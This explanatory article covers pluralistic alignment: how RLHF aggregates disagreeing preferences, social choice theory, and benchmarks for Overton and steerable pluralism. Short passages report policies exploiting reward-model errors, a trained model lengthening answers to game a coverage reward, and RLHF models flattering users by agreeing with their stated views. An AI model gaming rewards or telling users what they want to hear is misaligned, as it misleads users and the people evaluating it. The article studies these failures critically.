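# The pluralistic alignment framework and its machine learning workshops

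## How alignment from human feedback handles disagreement

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch that deals with disagreement among people. Because people hold different values, developers have to decide what a language model should do when its users would want different answers. The best-known definitions in the field come from the position paper *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The paper criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots on people's judgments, for fitting a model to an "average" preference.

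In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, a report on a May 2026 poll, 49% of Americans call abortion morally acceptable, for example, and 41% call it morally wrong. Suppose a developer shows people two chatbot answers about whether abortion is morally acceptable. Answer A calls it acceptable and answer B calls it wrong. If people choose in the same proportions as the poll, 54% choose A, leaving aside the tenth who took neither side. RLHF turns these choices into one number per answer, and A's number is slightly higher. The developer then trains the model to produce answers with high numbers. Depending on the strength of that training, the finished model may give answer A a little over half the time or nearly always. Nobody could tell from the two numbers alone that the public is divided.

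### From paired responses to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the canonical recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, it trained the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

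The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links people's choices to the numbers. If r(y) is the score of response y, then by assumption

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Equivalently, it minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the other one.

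In the abortion example, 49 of every 90 people choose A and 41 choose B. If g is A's score minus B's, the quantity to minimize is 49 log(1 + e^(−g)) + 41 log(1 + e^g). The minimum is at σ(g) = 49/90, so g = ln(49/41), or about 0.18. At this point the split can still be recovered, because applying σ to 0.18 gives A's 54% share.

The split can disappear in the final stage. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, write the goal of that stage as finding the policy π (the probabilities with which the model gives each possible response) that maximizes

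average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has drifted from the starting model π_base. Developers add this penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy trained to maximize reward without it ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A larger β weakens the penalty. The best policy under this objective, π*(y), is proportional to π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)).

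If the starting model gave A and B equally often, the trained model therefore gives them in the ratio (49/41)^β. With β = 1, A appears 54% of the time, as in the poll. With β = 10, it appears 86% of the time, and with β = 20, 97%. These values of β are illustrative, and real training only approximates the optimum, but the effect is general. Halpern and colleagues note that when β is large, even a small gap in reward can shift a lot of probability.

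RLHF is now only one part of the training a model receives after its initial training on text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with a revision dated November 2026) describes it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. RLHF remains the main tool for qualities that no program can check, and people are most likely to disagree about those qualities.

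### Disagreement as noise

RLHF methods assume that people's choices reflect one true reward function "up to noise", as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) puts it. Taken literally, this means that everyone in the abortion example gives A the same lead of 0.18 points, and that the people who picked B did so by chance. That is implausible for abortion, but the assumption is much more reasonable for tasks on which evaluators largely agree, and the method has worked well there.

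Many developers collect several people's labels for a pair, then keep only the majority's choice. In the example, every label becomes "A". The training loss then keeps falling as g grows, so the data no longer limit A's lead. A developer can instead train on the actual proportions, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that disagreement then only shrinks the margin between the two scores. A small margin can mean that everyone finds the answers about equally good, or that half the public firmly rejects one answer and the other half firmly rejects the other.

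*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref (roughly 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (roughly 12,000). Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers then sorted samples of these pairs by cause. Over 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The percentages for causes are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another when sorting them.

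Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and most of the disagreement had little to do with moral issues such as abortion. This weakens the view that RLHF mainly overrules moral minorities, at least on ordinary chatbot data. But it gives little support to the assumption that disagreement is noise, because a person who likes short answers will keep liking them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes how mismatches can add up for a user whose tastes are in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, and who gets a model that is wrong on all three.

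Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models handle contested pairs. They trained models on each dataset, starting from a small open model by Meta, and scored 500 held-out pairs from each. The Bradley-Terry models favored one response about as decisively where annotators had diverged as where they had agreed, even when trained on every individual label. In the two-answer calculation above, individual labels preserve the split exactly. A real reward model does worse, probably because it has only a handful of labels per pair and one set of parameters for all responses. Reward models trained to predict a distribution of scores for each response recovered at least some of the information about disagreement. They separated contested from agreed pairs better, by 0.16 on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

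InstructGPT's contractors also disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons, though the paper calls their 72.6% agreement rate quite high. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. The model also pleased labelers who had produced none of the training data, but those labelers came from the same vendors, so this result reveals little about the wider public.

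*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) grants that some disagreement reflects legitimate differences in values, but argues that some annotations don't reflect a preference, because the annotator had none before being asked to choose. A 54–46 split could come from two groups with firm views or from people with no stake in the answer. It would be a mistake to treat every split as pluralism or every split as error, and it is often impossible to tell which it is from the labels alone.

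### Social choice theory and Arrow's theorem

If annotators really disagree, fitting one score to all of them is a way of making a collective decision. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, political scientists and mathematicians, studies aggregation rules, which take in everyone's preferences and return a winner or a ranking for the group. An axiom is a precisely stated property that such a rule should satisfy in every case. For example, anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots.

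The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), a majority prefers B to C (13 to 10), and a majority prefers C to A (15 to 8). These majorities form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, picks A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, picks C.

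In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid trouble of this sort altogether. He considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for the following:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive: it compares every pair of options, and if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
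- Whether the group ranks A above B depends only on how individuals rank A against B. Opinions about C make no difference. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.

Arrow showed that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all of these conditions. The usual response is to relax the third condition, as the Borda count does. In the example above, it ranks B ahead of A by 24 points to 20, although a majority prefers A, because the position of C on each ballot affects how many points A and B receive.

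How far Arrow's theorem applies to RLHF is debatable. Majority rule satisfies every condition when there are only two possible answers, as in the abortion example, but language models can give endlessly many. However, the theorem concerns rankings of separate options, while RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilities, and *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that the formal conditions do not carry over directly. It draws the weaker lesson that no way of aggregating differing preferences is neutral between values. Lambert adds that some theorists contest the impossibility results by assuming that one can compare how much different people gain or lose, which rankings alone don't record. The weaker lesson seems right, and is reason enough to examine the aggregation rule inside RLHF.

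### Two position papers at one conference

In July 2024, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna published two position papers on this problem. Each had twelve authors, and the papers had no authors in common.

The paper by Conitzer and colleagues grew out of a workshop, Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety (SC4AI'23), held at the University of California, Berkeley, on December 6–8, 2023. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and the philosopher Wesley Holliday organized it. The workshop's page lists 27 participants, nine of whom co-wrote the paper. One was Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and wrote the textbook mentioned above. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert admitted that before the invitation he had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics dealt with the core problems of RLHF. Lambert was by then a prominent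 researcher on reward models, which suggests how little contact RLHF researchers had with those subfields.

The paper asks which people should judge a model's outputs, by what criteria, and how their judgments should be combined. It calls on developers to answer these questions openly, by making collective choice an explicit step in training or in the running system. It predicts that the resulting systems will be fairer, make fewer factual mistakes because more people have had a say, and be more widely accepted.

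Sorensen and colleagues, mostly computer scientists at the University of Washington, Stanford, MIT and the Allen Institute for AI, first posted "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" in February 2024. The paper defines three kinds of pluralism that a model could have. A model can cover the range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), follow a perspective it is told to reflect (steerable), or give each answer as often as a chosen population does (distributional). The paper also proposes benchmarks with more than one objective. Lambert found this approach "much more tractable" within existing academic work on RLHF, which is plausible, since a researcher can measure each property without first choosing a voting rule.

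Sorensen and colleagues offer five arguments for pluralism. First, users will want to customize their models, and developers need to know which values a model can be adapted to. Second, pluralism has technical benefits, because it makes use of variation among people that RLHF treats as noise, and it may make decisions easier to trace to their source. Third, general-purpose models serve many people and many tasks, so a single averaged objective is a poor test of them. Fourth, many modern societies consider accepting competing values to be a value in itself. Fifth, AI systems should reflect human diversity, partly because exposure to varied ideas improves deliberation and partly because unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

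The first three arguments should appeal even to a developer with no interest in political philosophy, and later findings on diverging preferences support the second. The fifth is less conclusive than it looks, because a society can contain diverse AI systems without any one of them being pluralistic. Conitzer and colleagues discuss this possibility, in which groups that disagree build separate models, but they also see dangers such as needless division between groups and conflict between their systems.

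The roadmap deliberately leaves open whose values should count. Its stated goal is "not to delineate exactly to whom or what to align" but to argue for clearer and more pluralistic approaches. On the abortion question, its definitions would allow a model to set out both views, answer as a Catholic or a secular liberal when told to, or give answer A 54% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues would have the developer first specify who has a stake in the answer and how to combine their views.

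## Overton pluralism and the range of reasonable answers

Asked whether abortion is morally acceptable, an Overton-pluralistic model sets out the views that reasonable people hold and doesn't choose between them. Sorensen and colleagues build up the idea in five definitions, for a query x and possible answers y:

- A **correct answer** is one that someone can verify conclusively, or one that the overwhelming majority of people of all backgrounds would accept.
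- A **reasonable answer** has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of a significant part of the population. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for example for safety.
- The **Overton window** W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers to x.
- A **response** is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in W(x). It can be a set of separate answers or one text that combines them.
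- A **model** M is Overton-pluralistic if it responds to queries in this way, so that M(x) = W(x).

The equals sign makes the last definition demanding. A model fails if it omits any reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one. On abortion, the 49% and 41% in Gallup's poll are enough to put both "acceptable" and "wrong" in the window. A third answer, that it depends on the circumstances, probably belongs there too.

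The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend it to any question without a single established answer, including which of several approaches to take in a mathematical proof. In their version, evidence can also qualify an answer for the window, whereas the political window depends only on public acceptance. *POW* (2025) instead uses "Overton window" to mean the range of political positions that a model will express.

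The definitions of "correct" and "reasonable" can overlap awkwardly because evidence and popularity can conflict. In some countries, for example, a large minority rejects human evolution. That view is reasonable because a significant part of the population agrees with it, even though the evidence makes its opposite correct. A developer has to decide which test takes priority, and for factual questions it should surely be the evidence. But some factual questions have no single correct answer because the answer depends on whose authority a person recognizes. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* collects 1,139 disputed claims of this kind from the database Wikidata. None of the four models it tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting them reason first did more harm than good.

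### Coverage and validity

Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying a population and grouping similar answers into clusters. The evaluator then polls people on which of these answers are reasonable and drops those below a minimum level of support. To evaluate a model's response, the evaluator extracts the views in it and compares them with the window. Another option is to list unreasonable answers too, and use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another, to check which answers on either list the response implies.

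Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, split the comparison into two measures. If H is the set of views that people support and V is the set of views in the model's response, then

coverage = |H ∩ V| / |H| and validity = |H ∩ V| / |V|.

Coverage is the share of supported views that the response includes. Validity is the share of the response's views that people support. (Elsewhere in machine learning these are called recall and precision.)

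Suppose a survey finds five supported views on whether schools should ban phones, and a model's answer presents three of them. Its coverage is 60% and its validity is 100%. If the developer asks for a wider range of opinion and the model adds three views that nobody in the survey holds, coverage stays at 60% and validity drops to 50%. A metric that only counted views would score the second answer higher, even though it is worse. An evaluator also has to merge paraphrases, or a model could raise its score by making the same point three times.

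Few researchers have measured Overton pluralism against the views of real people. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the form of pluralism each tested and the population it used, counting 38 entries because some papers tested several combinations. Only four entries concern Overton pluralism, and none compares countries or demographic groups. The count depends partly on how measures are labeled. For example, *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* calls its coverage measure distributional, while Wu and Bodhwani use that word only for measures that compare how often people and models give each answer.

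### Asking people whether an answer represents them

An early test in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to label responses to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues consider such questions unrealistic. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 open questions. Fifteen are about American political issues such as gun control and tariffs, and the other 45 cover broader topics ("Is piracy theft?", "Do you believe in God?").

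The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions, and each question had about 60 participants. Participants wrote down their own view and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also read at least ten statements by other participants and voted on whether they agreed with each one.

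An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online system for mapping opinion, used the votes to sort participants into groups, each representing one viewpoint. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since people approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers on each question, averaged across questions. A second, weighted score counts each group in proportion to its size.

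For instance, participants fell into six groups on gun control. An answer by OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of them, one with 61% of participants and one with about 5%. Its score on that question was therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score was 0.66.

Overall scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The differences between models were small, and only Gemma's score differed significantly from the average. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest, but on the rest DeepSeek V3 scored highest and o4-mini second lowest. Counting every viewpoint that at least one of the eight models covered brings the total to only 0.69. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best systems.

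*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes people's views from Reddit to avoid the cost of a survey. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 threads from three forums, which cover economics, politics and whether a person behaved badly in a personal conflict. Its method, PLURALEVAL, breaks the comments into single opinions, clusters them and summarizes each cluster. A language model then judges which summaries a response covers.

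Unlike OvertonBench, PLURALEVAL tests whether a model can produce the range of views on request. Mundada and colleagues told a reviewer that they prompt a model to list, say, ten opinions people might have about a situation. A model that can do this may still give one-sided answers by default. Even on request, the models listed fewer opposing views when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

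This result exposes a gap in how researchers usually test for pluralism. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can look pluralistic in aggregate and still fail each user who expresses an opinion. For example, a model might present both sides of the abortion debate to a neutral questioner but only one side to someone who has just called abortion murder. It would still pass a test that used only neutral questions.

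### How far automatic judges can replace people

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace their human raters on the political questions. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict that person's rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 error from using the mean of the person's other seven ratings.

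The paper nevertheless reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automatic scores, where 1 would mean that both put the eight models in the same order. But this figure is an average of eight runs, each of which replaced the human ratings of only one model with Gemini's predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the Gemini scores listed in the paper gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is seventh in the human ranking and first in Gemini's. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. A developer who used Gemini's scores to choose between models could easily choose the wrong one.

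Mundada and colleagues checked their judge on 100 pairs of a response and an opinion, and it agreed with two human annotators 80% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. In most of the errors, the judge was too lenient and accepted an opinion that was related to the one in the thread but subtly different. PLURALEVAL's coverage scores are therefore probably too high. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models still hold because the judge is lenient with all of them. That assumes it is equally lenient with each, but a model that writes in vague generalities might gain more than others.

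Extracting views from text is hard for language models. In *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, models overestimated how many viewpoints a text contained and misread passages where a writer concedes a point to the other side. An extractor with the same faults would credit a one-sided answer with views it mentions only to dismiss.

### Training a model to cover more views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains small models to give several perspectives without being asked. The researchers started from ValuePrism, a dataset that pairs social situations with 218,000 perspectives (values, rights and duties) written by a language model and reviewed by people. They removed near-duplicates and had a language model add perspectives until each situation had at least five. They call the result "human reference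 perspectives", although it is a model-written account of what people think, with some human checking.

The four models they trained have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate 16,000 sample answers, made up of a list of perspectives and a summary. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations followed, using a method called GRPO, which generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Apart from some rounding into steps, the reward is

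R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format,

where uniqueness is the share of the response's perspectives that are distinct from one another, and format is worth at most 0.2. A sentence-similarity model measures coverage by pairing perspectives in the response with reference perspectives. Each can be used only once, so a single vague sentence can't count as a match for several references. This rule turned out to be important. When the researchers dropped it, one model's score on situations with five references fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

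The table compares two of the trained models with untrained models explicitly asked for several perspectives. Modular Pluralism is an earlier system that combines several models trained on different communities' texts. The middle column gives the average score, out of 100, for how strongly responses imply the reference perspectives in held-out situations from the same dataset. The last column gives OvertonScores on an adapted version of OvertonBench, judged by a smaller Gemini model.

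| System | Held-out situations | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped both models on both tests. On the held-out situations, even the model with 3 billion parameters easily beat OpenAI's far larger GPT-5.4. On the OvertonBench questions, its gain was much smaller, and GPT-5.4 beat every trained model. The small models seem to have learned partly to cover more views and partly what perspectives in this dataset look like. The OvertonBench results also rely entirely on an automatic judge, whose reliability is open to doubt.

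A more basic problem is that the reward has no term for validity. If the answer about phones in schools covers three of the five supported views and its format is perfect, it earns 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. Adding three distinct views that nobody holds halves the answer's validity but leaves the reward at 1.4. Extra guesses therefore don't lower the reward, and some might raise it by matching a reference. The uniqueness term does deter padding by repetition. Response length leveled off during training with this term but kept growing without it, which Fu and colleagues interpret as the model exploiting the reward.

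### Who decides what is reasonable

Measuring the window requires deciding how much support a view needs. In OvertonBench, a single person can form a group, which can greatly affect the score. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered two of them and scored 0.15, even though those two groups contained 82% of the participants. The published figures imply that 50 of the 61 participants were in these two groups and that each of the other eleven formed a separate group. If each viewpoint had required at least two people, the same answer would have scored 1.0.

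OvertonBench scores are therefore low partly because the benchmark counts lone dissenters as part of the window, which the roadmap's definition would not do unless some evidence supported their views. But lone dissenters don't fully explain the low scores, because the weighted score, which a single person barely affects, still averaged only 0.48. This means a typical answer satisfied groups containing about half of the participants.

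Raising the threshold to 5%, for example, would exclude the views of any religious minority smaller than that. The weighted score needs no cutoff, but it gives a model more credit for representing the largest groups, a bias pluralism was supposed to correct. Voting rules that choose several winners, so that large enough minorities get one, might work better than a fixed cutoff. If developers instead remove views from the window by hand, the model will reflect their own idea of what is reasonable. Each of these options is arguably a collective decision.

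The range of reasonable answers also depends on which population is sampled. OvertonBench's window is American, and a view that is marginal in the United States may be the majority view elsewhere. Wu and Bodhwani propose putting each question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group considers defensible. A model's answer could then show which views have broad support and which are supported mainly within one group. This would clearly improve on a single national window, but it needs far more respondents.

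### False balance

A list of views can make them seem equally well supported. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly defined window could lead to false balance, as when a news report gives a fringe claim as much space as the scientific consensus. Measures such as the unweighted OvertonScore may encourage this, because they count a view held by one person as much as one held by forty.

Their remedy is to state how much support each answer has, or how certain it is. On abortion, a model could present both positions and add Gallup's figure for each. On evolution, it could report that many people reject the theory but that the evidence for it is overwhelming. A model needs to distinguish support from certainty because giving only the poll numbers on evolution would make the false balance worse.

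The remedy works only if the model can give accurate figures, and the roadmap notes that models had difficulty with this in 2024. Mundada and colleagues tested a simple version of the skill by asking models which of two opinions from a Reddit thread had received more votes. On the forum about personal conflicts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77% of the time when the two were at least ten votes apart. Its accuracy fell to 71% when the prompt included a user's belief. Models like this can often identify the more popular view, but stating percentages is harder, and Reddit's users are not a representative sample of the public. The test also did not measure whether seeing the figures gives readers a more accurate picture of the debate.

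### Long answers and definite answers

Sorensen and colleagues say that Overton pluralism only suits long responses, and that short answers require another form of pluralism. Ordinary alignment training already moves models some way toward Overton pluralism. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, it makes responses longer, and a single response then covers what the model would previously have spread over several. This suggests that a model's coverage could rise simply because it writes more. Fu and colleagues provide some evidence against that explanation for their own results, since their trained models covered more reference perspectives than the prompted ones while writing shorter responses. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect of verbosity on their ratings to future work. That effect is worth investigating because verbosity was the most common source of disagreement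 in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues examined.

Many people also want a definite answer, and may prefer a confident response to a survey of opinion. Sorensen and colleagues note that RLHF will make models more Overton-pluralistic only to the extent that users like such responses, and there is reason to doubt that they do. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which RLHF-trained models systematically favored agreeing with the user over giving a truthful or balanced response. If people reward agreement when they compare responses, training on their choices will work against pluralism for users with strong opinions.

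Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with an earlier study of perceived political bias. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to strike people as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models this could easily be chance. The weighted scores are a stronger reason for concern. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.52, and seven of the eight real models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree more about whether an answer represents them. Another possible explanation is that most people feel only partly represented when an answer gives every view a sentence or two.

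## Steerable pluralism and fidelity to a stated perspective

A person who feels only partly represented by a survey of opinion may want a model that takes up one view and answers from it. A Catholic user might want advice on abortion that fits Catholic teaching, and a novelist might want the same answer for a character. Steerable pluralism is the ability to do this on request. Sorensen and colleagues define it in three steps, for a query x:

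- The **steering attributes** A are the perspectives that a model should be able to reflect, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. One attribute can combine several of these.
- A response **faithfully reflects** an attribute a in A if it is consistent with a or follows from a.
- A model M is **steerably pluralistic** with respect to A if, given a query x and any a in A, its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a.

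Checking that a response is consistent with a perspective is a much weaker test than checking that it follows from that perspective, and it is too weak to be a useful measure of fidelity. The sentence "people disagree about abortion" is consistent with Catholicism, secular liberalism and nearly every other perspective, so a model that always gave it would pass for nearly every attribute.

The right measure also depends on the attribute. Sorensen and colleagues note that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a moral dilemma, whereas the members of a population may disagree about it. Wu and Bodhwani's count of pluralism research has 38 entries, 16 of which concern steerable pluralism. Seven of these steer models toward countries and nine toward subgroups, so surveys can usually supply the target.

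### Change and fidelity

A model that answers differently when told to speak for a group may still misrepresent the group. Wu and Bodhwani propose a diagnostic that separates the two. For a group g,

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_g, P_H),

where P_H is the distribution of the group's real answers, P₀ is the model's distribution without any instruction, and P_g is its distribution when told to represent the group. D is any measure of the distance between distributions. A simple choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

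Suppose a survey finds that a religious group is evenly split on whether abortion is acceptable. The numbers below are invented. Models 1 and 2 give the same answers by default but respond differently to the instruction.

| | Acceptable | Depends | Wrong | Distance to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group's answers | 40% | 20% | 40% | |
| Both models, no instruction | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 |
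| Model 1, instructed | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Model 2, instructed | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.50 |

Model 1 has Δ = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so the instruction brought it closer to the group. Model 2 has Δ = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Its answers changed four times as much as model 1's, but they now caricature the group and were closer to it without the instruction.

A model whose default answers already match the group cannot have a Δ above zero, and a model with a high Δ may still be far from the target, so the remaining distance is worth reporting too. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend rewording the instruction to see whether the improvement persists, and including questions on which groups hardly differ. A faithful model's answers to those questions should stay largely the same.

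A model may give the same answers as the perspective it is meant to follow but reach them differently. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, treat an organization's past decisions as the perspective to follow. They took 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, described each case by 45 yes-or-no features, and estimated how heavily the court weighted each feature. They then estimated how heavily each of ten language models weighted the same features and compared each model's weights with the court's by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions and 0 means no relation.

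The models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Telling the models which features the court weighted heavily raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from −0.06 to about 0.63 and GPT-5.4-nano's from −0.21 to about 0.70. The method is a rough guide to the court's reasoning, since the estimated weights only moderately predict its decisions. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest initial score, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to code the features.

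### Steering a model when it answers

The simplest way to steer a model is to describe the perspective in its prompt. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a more structured alternative, few-shot comparative regression, which selects one of several existing responses.

The target is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one per attribute. For each attribute, the researchers give a language model a definition and five scored examples from similar cases, and ask it to score all the candidate responses side by side. The system selects the response whose scores are closest to the target. Suppose a user wants high care (1) and low deference to authority (0). If response A scores 0.8 and 0.3, its distance from the target is √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36. If response B scores 0.5 and 0.9, its distance is √(0.5² + 0.9²) = 1.03, so the system selects A. The scores don't depend on the target,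 so the system can reuse them for another user.

Adams and colleagues adapted two datasets into what the roadmap calls trade-off steerable benchmarks. One contains chatbot replies to moral questions from Reddit, labeled by the moral concerns they express, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The other is HelpSteer2, whose labels cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method chose the right HelpSteer2 response in 68% of cases, compared with 57% when the prompt only described the target. Guessing between the two responses would give 50%. On the moral questions, the figures were only 59% and 55%.

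The random targets in these tests include odd requests, such as an answer low in correctness and coherence. Prompted models did badly when asked for low scores on every attribute, because they still leaned toward good responses. Few users would want such poor answers, so the method's advantage over prompting may be smaller on realistic requests. Its advantage when a user cares about many attributes at once is more relevant. On HelpSteer2, prompting fell to chance when the target specified all five attributes. *PICACO* similarly reports that models struggle to reconcile several values within a single prompt.

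Examples of what a group prefers can also steer a model as it writes a new response. Systems of this kind usually retrieve examples that resemble the user's prompt. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, argue that similarity is not enough, because two groups can share the same values but rank them differently. Their system, SPICA, adds two measures to similarity:

- **Stability** is high when members of the group give a response similar ratings, which suggests a shared norm.
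- **Contrast** is high when each member rates some responses much higher than others, which suggests that the choice matters to them.

If every member rates a refusal 1 out of 5 and a direct answer 5, the example has high stability and high contrast. If everyone rates both 3, the example is stable but shows only indifference.

The researchers recruited 544 Americans to rate responses and divided them into four groups by party and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. Another 120 people rated the final outputs. The table shows how much each group's ratings of GPT-4o's responses rose, on a five-point scale, compared with responses written without examples.

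| Group | Similar examples only | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, religious | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Democrats, not religious | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Republicans, religious | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Republicans, not religious | −0.11 | +0.05 |

SPICA removed the disadvantage for Republicans but served nonreligious Democrats less well. All the effects are tiny. SPICA's improvement over retrieval by similarity alone was not significant across the four groups together, and only just significant (p = 0.044) for nonreligious Republicans. With a smaller Llama model, SPICA made almost no difference. The more convincing result is that ordinary retrieval can help some groups and not others, even when each group supplies its own examples.

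### Written value profiles

A prompt can also describe an individual. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write a short profile of the values that might explain some of a person's past ratings. A second, fine-tuned model uses the profile to predict how the person will rate new items. When the item was choosing not to get a vaccine, this model predicted a 92% chance that someone with a "strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy" would call the choice moral, and a 94% chance that someone who puts the collective good first would call it immoral.

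The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person reduced the second model's prediction error (its cross-entropy loss). Suppose the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the person's past ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.15, so the profile preserves 75% of the usable information in the ratings. In the experiments, the best profiles preserved over 70% on all four larger datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments.

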